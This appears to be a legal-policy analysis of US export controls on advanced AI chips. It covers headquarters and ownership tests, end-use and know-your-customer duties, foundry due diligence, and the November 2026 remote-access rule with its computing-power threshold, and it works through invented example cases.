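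Lawyers have also asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS left this question open in its May 2026 guidance and arguably added to the uncertainty by referring to "ultimate parent companies". The plural may mean nothing, since BIS was writing about several entities at once. But if a company can have two ultimate parents, a 49 percent owner that appoints the chief executive and can veto the budget might be one of them. The argument is stronger if the other 51 percent is split among small investors.

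The Affiliates Rule would not cover the venture even if the Chinese owner were on the Entity List, because a 49 percent stake is below the rule's 50 percent threshold. If a second listed owner held 1 percent, the rule would apply. BIS also warned in the Federal Register that a large minority stake or shared board members are a red flag, a warning sign that the seller must look into before shipping.

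A venture is harder to classify when three Chinese companies own 20 percent each than when one owns 49 percent. The three together own a majority, but none is obviously the parent. The Affiliates Rule would add their stakes together if all three were listed, but BIS gave no instruction to do so under the headquarters test.

A Chinese group might sell its overseas data centers to a new Singapore company owned by some of the group's former executives. (Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming business, has faced questions about its independence.) If the separation is real, the new company has no Chinese parent and the headquarters test doesn't apply to it. If the group secretly keeps control through people who hold the shares on its behalf, it is arguably still the ultimate parent, but this would be hard to prove.

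The test also covers chips "for" a company headquartered in D:5 or Macau, so if the Singapore company is buying the chips to pass them on to the Chinese group, the seller needs a license regardless of who owns the Singapore company. Before the November 2026 rule, it was much less clear whether chips that the group only rented were also "for" it, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of such past arrangements "contestable".

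The Affiliates Rule was meant to deal with newly created companies, but it would restrict this one only if the group were listed and had kept at least half the shares. Otherwise, BIS must first notice the new company. It can then add the company to the Entity List by name or, under section 744.23, tell particular sellers that they need a license to supply it because the risk of diversion is too high.

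### Is headquarters a good proxy for risk?

The argument for the test is that a chip's location shows very little about who benefits from it. A Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia and copy the weights to Beijing the same day. The parent can order its subsidiary to hand over whatever it makes, and the Chinese government can pressure the parent, whose executives and assets are within its reach. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to assist with state intelligence work. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies headquartered in countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models, and a headquarters test fits that purpose. A seller can also check where a customer is headquartered more easily than what the customer plans to do.

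The test works best against large, well-known buyers. A Chinese internet company with tens of thousands of employees can't convincingly become Singaporean by renting an office there. The test works worst against small companies set up to evade it, because a new company with a few directors and a bank account can have its headquarters almost anywhere. Critics can object that a headquarters is easy to change, and BIS made much the same complaint about the Entity List when it issued the Affiliates Rule.

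A fixed ownership threshold would be clearer, but evaders could keep ownership just below it. BIS acknowledged this problem to some extent when it invited comments on whether the 50 percent threshold in the Affiliates Rule should be lower. Leaving "ultimate parent" undefined makes evaders less certain that they are safe, but it also creates uncertainty for honest sellers, who are strictly liable for violations. The November 2026 rule adds a duty to check for any direct or indirect ownership "or control" by persons in D:5 or Macau. This check is broader than the headquarters test, but finding Chinese ownership does not by itself mean that the seller needs a license.

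The test also covers many harmless companies. A Lebanese bank's subsidiary in Dubai meets it because Lebanon is in group D:5, even if the bank only wants to detect card fraud. A Chinese online retailer that wants to recommend shoes also meets it. BIS partly accepted this objection in November 2026, when it exempted commercial recommender systems from the new control on data centers because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption doesn't apply to the headquarters test, so a data center in Japan can rent H200s to the retailer for its recommendations without a license, but a dealer needs a license to sell it the same chips for the same work and will probably not get one.

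One reason to treat the sale more strictly is that a company that owns its chips can switch from recommending products to training a language model without asking anyone. This is an argument for requiring a license, so that BIS can review the buyer and set conditions, but a weaker argument for a presumption of denial.

The headquarters test also misses some dangerous customers. A Malaysian company with no Chinese owners could train models for the Chinese military, and the seller would not learn this from where the company is headquartered.

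## What the chips are used for and what a seller is taken to know

BIS relies on end-use controls to stop a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners from training models for the Chinese military. These controls require a license because of what an item will be used for, whatever its destination. They existed long before concerns about AI chips. Ordinary pumps and machine tools can help make a nuclear weapon, and no list of sensitive goods could cover everything a weapons program buys. Many end-use controls, which lawyers call catch-all controls, therefore apply to any item under US jurisdiction once the seller knows of a forbidden use.

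### Supercomputers, weapons and military intelligence

The October 2022 control on supercomputers in China, which also covers some less advanced items, was the first end-use control aimed at this kind of computing. BIS revised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 of 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) Reaching the 64-bit threshold takes 1,493 H200s, which fill about 187 servers and fit easily into that space. A system that meets the definition is a supercomputer whatever it computes, even if it is used only to forecast the weather.

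The weapons controls cover nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. A seller who knows that a buyer will use an item to develop or make any of these generally needs a license, even if the item is an office laptop.

BIS treats military use and military-intelligence use separately. The military control covers work on weapons and other military equipment, including repairs, so an army depot that schedules truck repairs with a language model is a military user. For China, this control applies only to a list of items. The military-intelligence control applies to every item under the EAR, but only if the work supports an intelligence or reconnaissance organization, such as a unit that sorts satellite photographs of foreign ports, in the armed forces of China or certain other countries.

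An H200 bound for China needs a license whatever its use, so end-use controls matter most for weaker chips and for data centers in countries such as Japan, where the destination alone does not trigger a license requirement.

### When training a model requires a license

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the agency also explained how the catch-all controls apply to AI training. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that may require a license:

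- supplying advanced chips or servers to anyone, such as a data center company, that will use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau
- switching chips already in place to a user who will train models for such a party
- helping with such training as a "US person", a term that includes American citizens and companies and anyone in the United States

None of this requires a license under the policy statement unless the person also knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That condition is easy to overlook because BIS stated it once, above the list, but repeated the part about Chinese and other D:5 customers in every item. The statement therefore applies only if a seller knows both whom the training is for and what the finished model will do.

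BIS wrote only about training, which it described as feeding a model large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates and improves its output. The underlying control on military intelligence isn't limited to training, so chips that run a finished model for an intelligence unit can also need a license.

The November 2026 rule has no weapons condition for data centers that supply significant computing power, meaning more than about 757 H200s' worth, to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau. Suppose a dealer in Tokyo sells 2,000 H200s to a Japanese data center, and knows that the data center will devote all of them to one customer:

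| What the dealer knows about the work | License under the May 2025 statement? | License under the November 2026 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a language model for a Beijing developer with no known military customers | No | Yes |
| Training a model that helps a Chinese shipyard design conventional warships | No, unless military intelligence is involved | Yes |
| Training a model that analyzes images for Chinese military intelligence | Yes | Yes |
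| Ranking products for a Chinese online retailer | No | No |
| Training a fraud detector for a Japanese bank | No | No |

The Beijing developer is the hardest case under the 2025 statement because its model can do many things and the army could be a customer next year. BIS had determined that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses in D:5 countries. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets the May 2025 documents as preparation for cases in which the government argues that a seller must have been aware of the likely use. But the potential for such a use does not make it probable. If training any capable model for any Chinese company implied a high probability of use by military intelligence, the weapons condition would be redundant, and BIS would have had much less need for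 the 2026 rule.

BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" these uses, even if they had broken no rule. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) objects that this threatens to punish companies that lacked the required knowledge, or whose work had no other connection to the EAR. BIS can answer that a listing restricts future sales rather than penalizing past ones. But that distinction makes little difference to a data center company that depends on American chips. It could follow the regulations exactly and still lose its supply because of what a customer's model might one day do.

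### The exemption for recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which products, videos or posts a person is likely to choose and ranks them accordingly. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted "commercial recommender systems" from the data center control, giving as examples those that online retailers and social media companies use. Because the exemption is limited to "commercial" systems, it presumably doesn't cover one that ranks intercepted messages for a spy agency.

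The agency's stated reason, a smaller threat to national security, is hard to dispute for shopping. It is less obvious for social media, because the same rule names "weaponized disinformation" as a danger, and a popular video app's ranking system determines what a great many people see. But chip controls would be a poor remedy for that, because a company that wants to promote propaganda can adjust its ranking software without buying any H200s.

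The exemption is harder to apply when one cluster is used for two purposes. Suppose a Chinese video company rents all 2,000 H200s in the Japanese data center. The chips rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, when fewer people are watching.

The daytime ranking work is exempt, but the night work is training, and it uses chips with a combined TPP of nearly 32 million, above the threshold of 12 million. The company probably can't avoid the threshold by training for only half the day, because TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how many hours they run. A dealer who knows the plan should therefore apply for a license.

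The video company has a better argument if the language model reads captions and comments to help the app rank videos more accurately, because the model is then arguably part of the recommender system. The argument is much weaker if the company also offers the model to the public as a chatbot. The company could instead limit the night training to 700 chips, whose combined TPP is about 11 million. That would keep it under the threshold if the chips that only rank videos don't count. This is a sensible reading of the exemption, but a careful operator would confirm it with BIS.

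Under the rule, a seller's duty depends on what it knew "at the time of the transaction", as Morrison Foerster put it. If the company's only plan when the dealer shipped the chips was to rank videos, the dealer needed no license. If the night training starts six months later, the data center needs the license instead.

### What counts as knowledge

BIS can hold a seller strictly liable for shipping H200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary, because the subsidiary's ownership is already established at the time of the sale. A chip is used only after the sale, so end-use controls depend on what the seller knows. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that the EAR define knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen, as well as certainty or near certainty. The government can infer that awareness if a seller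 consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more.

Under the know-your-customer guidance in the EAR, a seller who sees nothing suspicious can normally rely on what the customer says, and has no general duty to investigate. But if there is a red flag, the seller must ask about the use, the user or the destination, and reconsider the sale in light of the answers. If there is an innocent explanation, the sale can go ahead. If doubts remain, the seller should hold the shipment and either apply for a license or take the question to BIS.

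A seller who notices a red flag and ships anyway, without asking about it, gives prosecutors evidence of conscious disregard, although the red flag alone doesn't prove that the seller knew of a forbidden use. Companies also can't protect themselves by keeping their staff ignorant, which BIS calls self-blinding. A sales manager who tells the team never to ask where servers will end up makes the company's position worse.

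BIS can also change what sellers know by publishing information. Morrison Foerster noted that the guidance documents of May 2025 are not regulations, but together they set new standards for what the industry should know and check. One of them concerned advanced chips designed in China, which BIS said were likely made in violation of US rules. A company that later used such chips could hardly claim to be unaware of that risk.

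The Bureau of Industry and Security made the November 2026 duty to check who owns a customer part of the "robust due diligence" that chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must carry out. A seller of these chips can therefore no longer wait for something suspicious before asking questions.

### The warning signs, tried on an order from Manila

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds eleven warning signs for chip sales to the older general ones. They are easier to judge against a specific order, such as the invented one below.

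In December 2026, a company in Manila orders 256 servers from a dealer in Tokyo, each with eight H200s. The Philippines is not in the country groups for which these chips require an export license, nor is it one of the five countries BIS added in November. The buyer registered in March 2024 and says it will rent the chips to game studios and universities. Its owner is a company in the British Virgin Islands that won't name its shareholders. The English version of the buyer's website advertises regional cloud services, while the Chinese version offers "overseas training capacity" to AI developers. The buyer wants the servers delivered to a freight forwarder's warehouse. It says they will end up in a data center north of the city, whose manager can confirm only 1.5 megawatts of free power.

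| Warning sign | In this order? |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Yes, it didn't exist |
| The customer did receive some before then, but its purchases rose sharply afterward | No |
| The only address is a home, and the order is too large for personal use | No |
| The company has almost no online presence, or its website differs suspiciously between languages | Yes |
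| The final address is unknown, or the seller can't establish where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered | Yes, the parent is unclear |
| The named recipient is in a business, such as freight forwarding, that has no need for so many chips | Yes |
| The customer shares an address with a party on a US restricted list, or has a similar one | No |
| The supposed user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | No, it has its own office |
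| The buyer is in a country that already requires a license for the chips | No |
| The data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | Yes |
| A cloud company can't confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China | Yes, it declines to |

Six of the eleven signs are present, but some are weaker evidence than others. Demand for AI computing rose sharply after 2022, so many honest cloud companies are young. Freight forwarders also handle a lot of legitimate cargo.

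The data center's electricity supply is stronger evidence. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10.2 kilowatts, so 256 of them need about 2.6 megawatts at full power, before cooling. The data center has 1.5 megawatts, which could run 147 servers at full power. The buyer may be planning to expand, or the other 109 servers may be going somewhere else.

The Chinese web page and the refusal to say where customers are headquartered matter most. Under the November 2026 rule, the order exceeds the threshold and needs a license if companies headquartered in China rent more than about 37 percent of the cluster.

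BIS recommends that sellers obtain a copy of a new customer's business license, a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what, the installation address, and the headquarters locations of the customer and its ultimate parent. The data center should confirm in writing that the user is allowed to operate there and that the building can run the servers. A visit or an independent audit can show whether that is true.

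Say the buyer produces a share register that names a family in Manila, and a contract for 3 megawatts. If genuine, those documents address the concern about the parent and most of the concern about power. But the buyer also deletes the Chinese page and sends a one-line statement that it has no Chinese customers. The dealer now has the statement that BIS suggested, but also has good reason not to believe it. A list of signed tenants or a right to audit them would help. Without something like that, the dealer should apply for a license or turn the order down, because BIS could point to the deleted page as evidence that the dealer was aware of a high probability of Chinese use.

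BIS also recommended additional scrutiny for data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of these servers, enough for about 7,800 H200s. The 2026 threshold comes to about 95 servers, which draw just under one megawatt, so a dealer that applied extra scrutiny only to 10-megawatt sites would miss many of the data centers that the newer rule covers.

### When the seller is a chip factory

A foundry is a factory that makes chips other companies design and sell. It knows in detail how to make a customer's chip, but may not know what the chip is for or who will get it.

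In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found silicon made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC had stopped supplying it in 2020. The silicon matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

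That same week, BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents the rule as a response to companies that had asked how to confirm that a chip falls below the control limits, and promises foundries "objective, bright-line rules". Companies had wanted such guidance since 2022, but the timing suggests the Huawei discovery made it urgent. Foundries had about two weeks, until January 31, to comply.

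The rule reversed the burden of proof for logic chips made with roughly the last decade's manufacturing technology (the "16/14 nanometer" generation or newer), which include the processors in most phones. When a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip, BIS presumes that it belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer intended it for data centers. The exporter must treat the chip as controlled unless it can overcome that presumption.

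Overcoming the presumption is easy for well-known designers because a foundry can rely on what approved or authorized designers state about their own chips. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, and the 2025 rule also authorized others based in friendly countries for a time. For all other designers, the foundry or an approved packaging company had to count transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. A finished package with fewer than 30 billion transistors overcame the presumption, and the limit was to rise in later years for packages without high-bandwidth memory.

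The transistor count is a rough substitute for TPP that a manufacturer can check without trusting the designer. Nvidia's A100 has about 54 billion transistors and a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 limit, so a chip of similar design with fewer than 30 billion transistors would fall well below it. The count also applies to the finished package, so a designer can't get around it by ordering several small pieces of silicon and having someone else join them into a powerful processor.

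In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed these options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. According to Morrison Foerster, the options affected depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS left fewer options to designers in places where advanced chips need a license, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. BIS wants oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

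This closes a route that a front company in Singapore might have used, but it also burdens designers who have nothing to do with data centers. A Singapore start-up with a 20-billion-transistor chip for cars could have used the foundry's transistor count to show that its product was harmless. Now it may first need BIS's approval, or a foundry willing to apply for a license.

### Can anyone see what a chip is doing?

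The argument for basing controls on use is that a chip's use determines how dangerous it is, and that someone bound by the rules can observe that use. On this view, governments should control only the dangerous uses.

The claim that danger depends on how a chip is used is mostly right. The same H200 can recommend shoes or help to design a missile, and a rule that stops both sales blocks a lot of legitimate trade to prevent the dangerous use. But the claim is weaker for general-purpose models. A language model that a company trained to answer customers' questions may also be able to write malicious software. For such models, capability matters more than the developer's intent. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons in much the same way in the 2026 rule, where it expresses concern about models "capable of supporting" military and intelligence work.

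The claim that someone can observe how the chips are used is weaker. The seller sees only an order, an address and whatever the customer chooses to say. A data center operator is closer to the computing, but its customers may encrypt their data, and few would rent from an operator that insisted on reading it. Even an operator who could watch the chips directly would see the same multiplication of large grids of numbers whether the model was learning from recipes or satellite photographs.

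Defenders of end-use controls can reply that contracts, logs and the scale of use reveal a lot about what the chips are doing, without anyone reading the data. The contract identifies the customer, the number of chips and the length of the rental. An operator's logs show how many chips worked together and for how long, and its meters show how much electricity they used. These records can help distinguish training a large model, which keeps all the chips working in step, sometimes for weeks, from ranking videos for viewers, which produces a stream of brief tasks that rises and falls with the audience.

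The number of chips also limits what a customer could have done. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the 2,048 H200s in the Manila order would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in a month. They would need about four years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. An operator can work this out without knowing anything about the model. BIS already assumes that data centers can track their users to some degree. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the final recipient to have "rigorous" customer checks that prevent unauthorized remote access.

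The reply works for some uses and not for others. An operator that wants to know whether a Chinese company is training a large model in its building can usually find out, unless the company rents under other names or spreads the work across several providers. The operator is much less likely to learn that a small job is for military intelligence. An intelligence unit could adapt a free open-weight model to its own photographs on a few dozen chips, and nothing in the contract, the logs or the electricity bill would look unusual. The operator also has a financial reason not to investigate closely, since the customer pays the rent.

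The May 2025 policy statement has a serious weakness because it depends on the purpose of the finished model, which is what outsiders find hardest to see. The 2026 rule is easier to enforce because it depends mainly on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it gets. But its exemption for recommender systems again depends on the model's purpose. The logs from the Japanese data center would show 2,000 chips working in sync through the night, but they would look much the same whether the video company was training a chatbot or a new ranking model, which is exempt.

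## Renting computing power from abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy H200s could usually rent them. Suppose an AI developer in Hangzhou wants 1,000 of these chips. A dealer needs a license to sell them to the developer's subsidiary in Japan and will probably not get one. But a Japanese data center could buy the chips and rent the developer remote access. The developer's engineers could then train a model from Hangzhou and download the weights.

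Many companies rented computing power from abroad. Chinese firms dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia, where data centers lease out the latest American chips, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

### Why renting was not exporting

A customer who rents a server sends it data and gets back results, without any controlled machine crossing a border or changing hands. BIS addressed this arrangement in a series of advisory opinions, which are written answers to questions about particular situations. In January 2009 it concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

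Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that if an engineering firm designs a part on a rented computer and downloads the design abroad, the firm is the exporter, not the cloud company. BIS said in 2011 that the cloud company therefore doesn't need licenses for foreign IT staff who can see its customers' controlled data. Under the 2014 opinion, a customer who runs a program on the provider's machine without downloading it has not received an export of the program.

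These were sensible answers at the time. Latham & Watkins credit the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow rapidly, because companies didn't have to treat every customer's visit as a possible export. But BIS was answering narrow questions and never meant the opinions to be a complete set of rules for cloud computing. They became a problem after October 2022, when the United States began to restrict chips whose value lies in the computing they do, because a company that wants to train a model has little reason to care whether the chips are in its own building.

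### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The Commerce Department first tried customer checks, proposing in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The department relied on emergency powers against cyberattacks rather than the EAR. Under the proposal, the government would have learned who was renting, but no one would have needed a license. The rule also covered only American providers and their foreign resellers, so a Japanese company renting out its own H200s would not have had to report anything. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

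The AI Diffusion Rule was also intended, in part, to restrict China's access to computing power through offshore data centers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026). BIS never enforced the rule.

In Congress, the main proposal is the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. As of mid-November 2026, it had passed only the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*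 (2026). If the Senate has not acted by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US jurisdiction that is in a different location from the user. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers "reckless, or negligent" access as well as deliberate access.

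The bill would not by itself require a license for anything, because BIS would still have to write the rules. Latham & Watkins point out that the authority extends far beyond AI chips, since it could cover nearly anything subject to the EAR that can be used over a network. The Senate version lists some dangers, including training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations. The 2024 version also mentioned quantum computers.

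Other Senate bills concern the hardware. ABC News lists proposals to let Congress review licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access before Congress acted. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered the rule and supplied its text, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

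The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items if the seller knows that they will go into a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. As in the headquarters test, a company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule depends on the customer's headquarters and covers data centers "wherever located", although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as applying to data centers in countries under arms embargoes.

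According to Morrison Foerster, Section 744.24 covers everything in 3A090 (except separate high-bandwidth memory), 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. That includes the weaker chips in 3A090.b, so a data center can't avoid the rule by installing those, though it can install more of them before it reaches the threshold.

A dealer is liable only for what it knows when it ships the chips. In the case of the video company that later trained a language model at night, the dealer is liable only if it knew of that plan at the time of shipment. This rule has to be more lenient than the headquarters test, which imposes strict liability, because nobody can check who a data center's future customers will be.

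If the customers change later, the Bureau of Industry and Security places the duty to get a license on the owner or operator of the data center, or on any other party that makes the transfer. An operator that bought its chips in 2024, before these requirements existed, still needs a license to start supplying Chinese customers above the threshold.

### Direct and indirect supply

The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. Without the word "indirect", a Chinese company could have avoided the rule by renting through a middleman. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, at a data center in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. Computing power supplied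 this way counts toward the threshold even if the Chinese user has no contract with the data center's owner.

The word "for" also covers work done on another company's behalf. Suppose a consultancy in Singapore rents 1,000 H200s in Japan, trains a model commissioned by a company in Hangzhou, and hands over the weights. The Hangzhou company never uses the chips, but the consultancy trained the model for it, so the data center's supplier should treat the project as covered if it knows about the plan.

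It is less clear whether the rule covers a Chinese company that sends questions to a finished model on someone else's servers. In ordinary language the company is buying answers, and in its 2014 opinion BIS treated the use of online software as something other than an export. But BIS says it wants to control computing power used to run advanced models as well as to train them, and answering the company's questions uses that power. An operator that devotes 1,000 chips to answering one Chinese company's questions would be unwise to assume that the rule doesn't apply.

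### No minimum share of American content

A foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts is normally outside the EAR. The usual limit is 25 percent of the product's value, or 10 percent for a few destinations. Export lawyers call this the *de minimis* rule. Under it, a foreign manufacturer does not need American permission just because its product contains one American component.

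Foreign-made systems are ordinarily exempt if covered American parts make up a small enough share of their value. Morrison Foerster explains that, under Section 744.24, sellers can't rely on this exception if there is knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain. Suppose a German company builds a $10 million computing system that contains $2 million of covered American chips. At 20 percent, the system would ordinarily fall below the limit, but the company needs a license if it knows the system is going to a data center that serves Chinese companies above the threshold.

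### Review, deadlines and shipments under way

Renting chips is easier than buying them, at least on paper. If the Hangzhou developer's subsidiary in Japan applies to buy 1,000 H200s, it faces the presumption of denial that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept in January 2026. If a Japanese data center applies to buy the same chips and rent all of them to the subsidiary, BIS will review that application case by case.

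There is a reasonable case for treating rented computing power differently from machines the customer owns. An independent operator can watch how much computing its customer uses and cut the customer off if BIS revokes the license. It can do neither once the customer owns the machines. But the operator can't take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded. BIS can prevent that only by refusing the license or limiting the work in advance, so the conditions it attaches to licenses will largely determine how strict the policy is.

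Data centers that already supplied restricted companies above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Applying by that date isn't enough. The EAR also give the agencies up to 90 days to decide an application or send it to the President, and that period can pause while they wait for answers. An operator that applied on the first day could therefore miss the deadline through no fault of its own. BIS says that operators who continue without a license will "face future export restrictions".

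The rule also gives 30 days of conditional relief, until December 19, 2026, to shipments already on their way when it took effect.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An operator finds aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of all the chips. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold of 12 million. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, and at that ratio the threshold is about 759 chips.

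Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H200, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips that stay within the threshold | Eight-chip servers needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 301 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |

A fixed threshold therefore allows fewer chips with each new generation, and it allows very little computing power compared with what the leading developers use. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s. Their combined 1.58 billion TPP was about 130 times the threshold, and developers have built much larger clusters since. 757 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would need more than ten years to reach the AI Diffusion Rule's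 threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

But a company doesn't need a frontier cluster to train a useful model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At the same efficiency, 757 H200s could do the same training in about five months. V3 is well behind today's best models, but it was among the strongest open models of its time. So the threshold stops a Chinese company from renting enough chips at one site to compete at the frontier, but still lets it rent enough to train a model like V3.

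### Two linked sites

The threshold applies to a single data center or a group of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that run as one because their networks let them pool machines, spread jobs across sites and keep copies of the same data.

An operator might have one site in Osaka and another in Tokyo, each renting 7,000,000 TPP (about 442 H200s) to Chinese companies. If the sites are independent, neither reaches the threshold and the operator doesn't need a license. If they are linked, their combined 14,000,000 TPP exceeds the threshold and the operator needs one. To get back below the threshold, it would have to stop renting about 127 of the 884 chips to Chinese companies.

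Two sites can count as one however far apart they are, even if one is in Brazil, because digital links count. It is harder to decide how much networking is enough. Two buildings that shift jobs to whichever has spare chips clearly qualify, while two that share only an owner and a billing office probably don't. Most cloud companies' sites are somewhere in between, since customers can store backups at a second site and log in to both with one account.

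Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. In this example, the operator could keep its Chinese customers' work in Osaka entirely apart from their work in Tokyo. Whether that is enough would depend on whether BIS looks at the links between the Chinese customers' chips or the links between the buildings as a whole.

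The customer can also create the link. A Chinese company might rent 442 H200s from one operator in Osaka and another 442 from an unrelated operator in Tokyo, then run its own software across both. Each operator sees a customer below the threshold. An operator with no reason to suspect the other contract lacks the knowledge that the rule requires.

### Several customers at one site

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies rent chips at a single data center in Osaka. One rents 300 H200s and the other two rent 250 each. Each rents far fewer than 757, but together they rent 800, with an aggregate TPP of 12,665,600.

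The operator should assume that it needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually writes of computing power supplied to "companies", in the plural, and the threshold is on "aggregate" power. Both suggest that the threshold applies to all such customers combined. A Chinese company might argue that it is 12,000,000 TPP per customer, because BIS at one point describes the control as covering a significant volume supplied to "an entity" headquartered in one of these places. But a data center could then serve a hundred Chinese companies with 700 chips each without a license, which would defeat a rule that BIS says is about what a data center supplies.

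If the three contracts began at different times, the last one causes the problem. The first two customers have 550 chips between them, so the operator could have signed them without a license. The third customer brings the total to 800. The operator can either offer that customer no more than 207 chips or apply for a license before the work begins, since the change of use requires the license.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

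The November rule also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, Wiley's lawyers hold that before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a license.

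Since 2023, selling chips "for" a Chinese company has required a license, so whether a seller needs one to supply a data center that rents to Chinese companies can depend on what "for" means. Consider two data centers from 2025. The first bought 20,000 H200s for general use, and a Chinese company later rented 500 of them by the month. The second ordered 10,000 H200s only after a Chinese company had signed a five-year contract for all of them and chosen the servers and network equipment. The second data center's supplier was arguably filling the Chinese company's order, even though the invoice named the data center. It is hard to say that anyone sold the first data center's chips for the Chinese company.

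BIS can reconcile a strict reading with its old opinions, which were about whether a provider exports anything by supplying computing power, not whether a dealer needed a license to ship the chips to the data center. On this view, a cloud company could have been providing a lawful service on machines that someone else had shipped unlawfully.

But BIS's own conduct suggests that it did not think all such sales already required a license. Its May 2025 policy statement on training models for Chinese companies kept the weapons and military-intelligence condition, which would have been unnecessary if they did. In the November rule, BIS says it is establishing "new restrictions" and lets existing services continue for 90 days while operators apply, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought those services had been illegal from the start.

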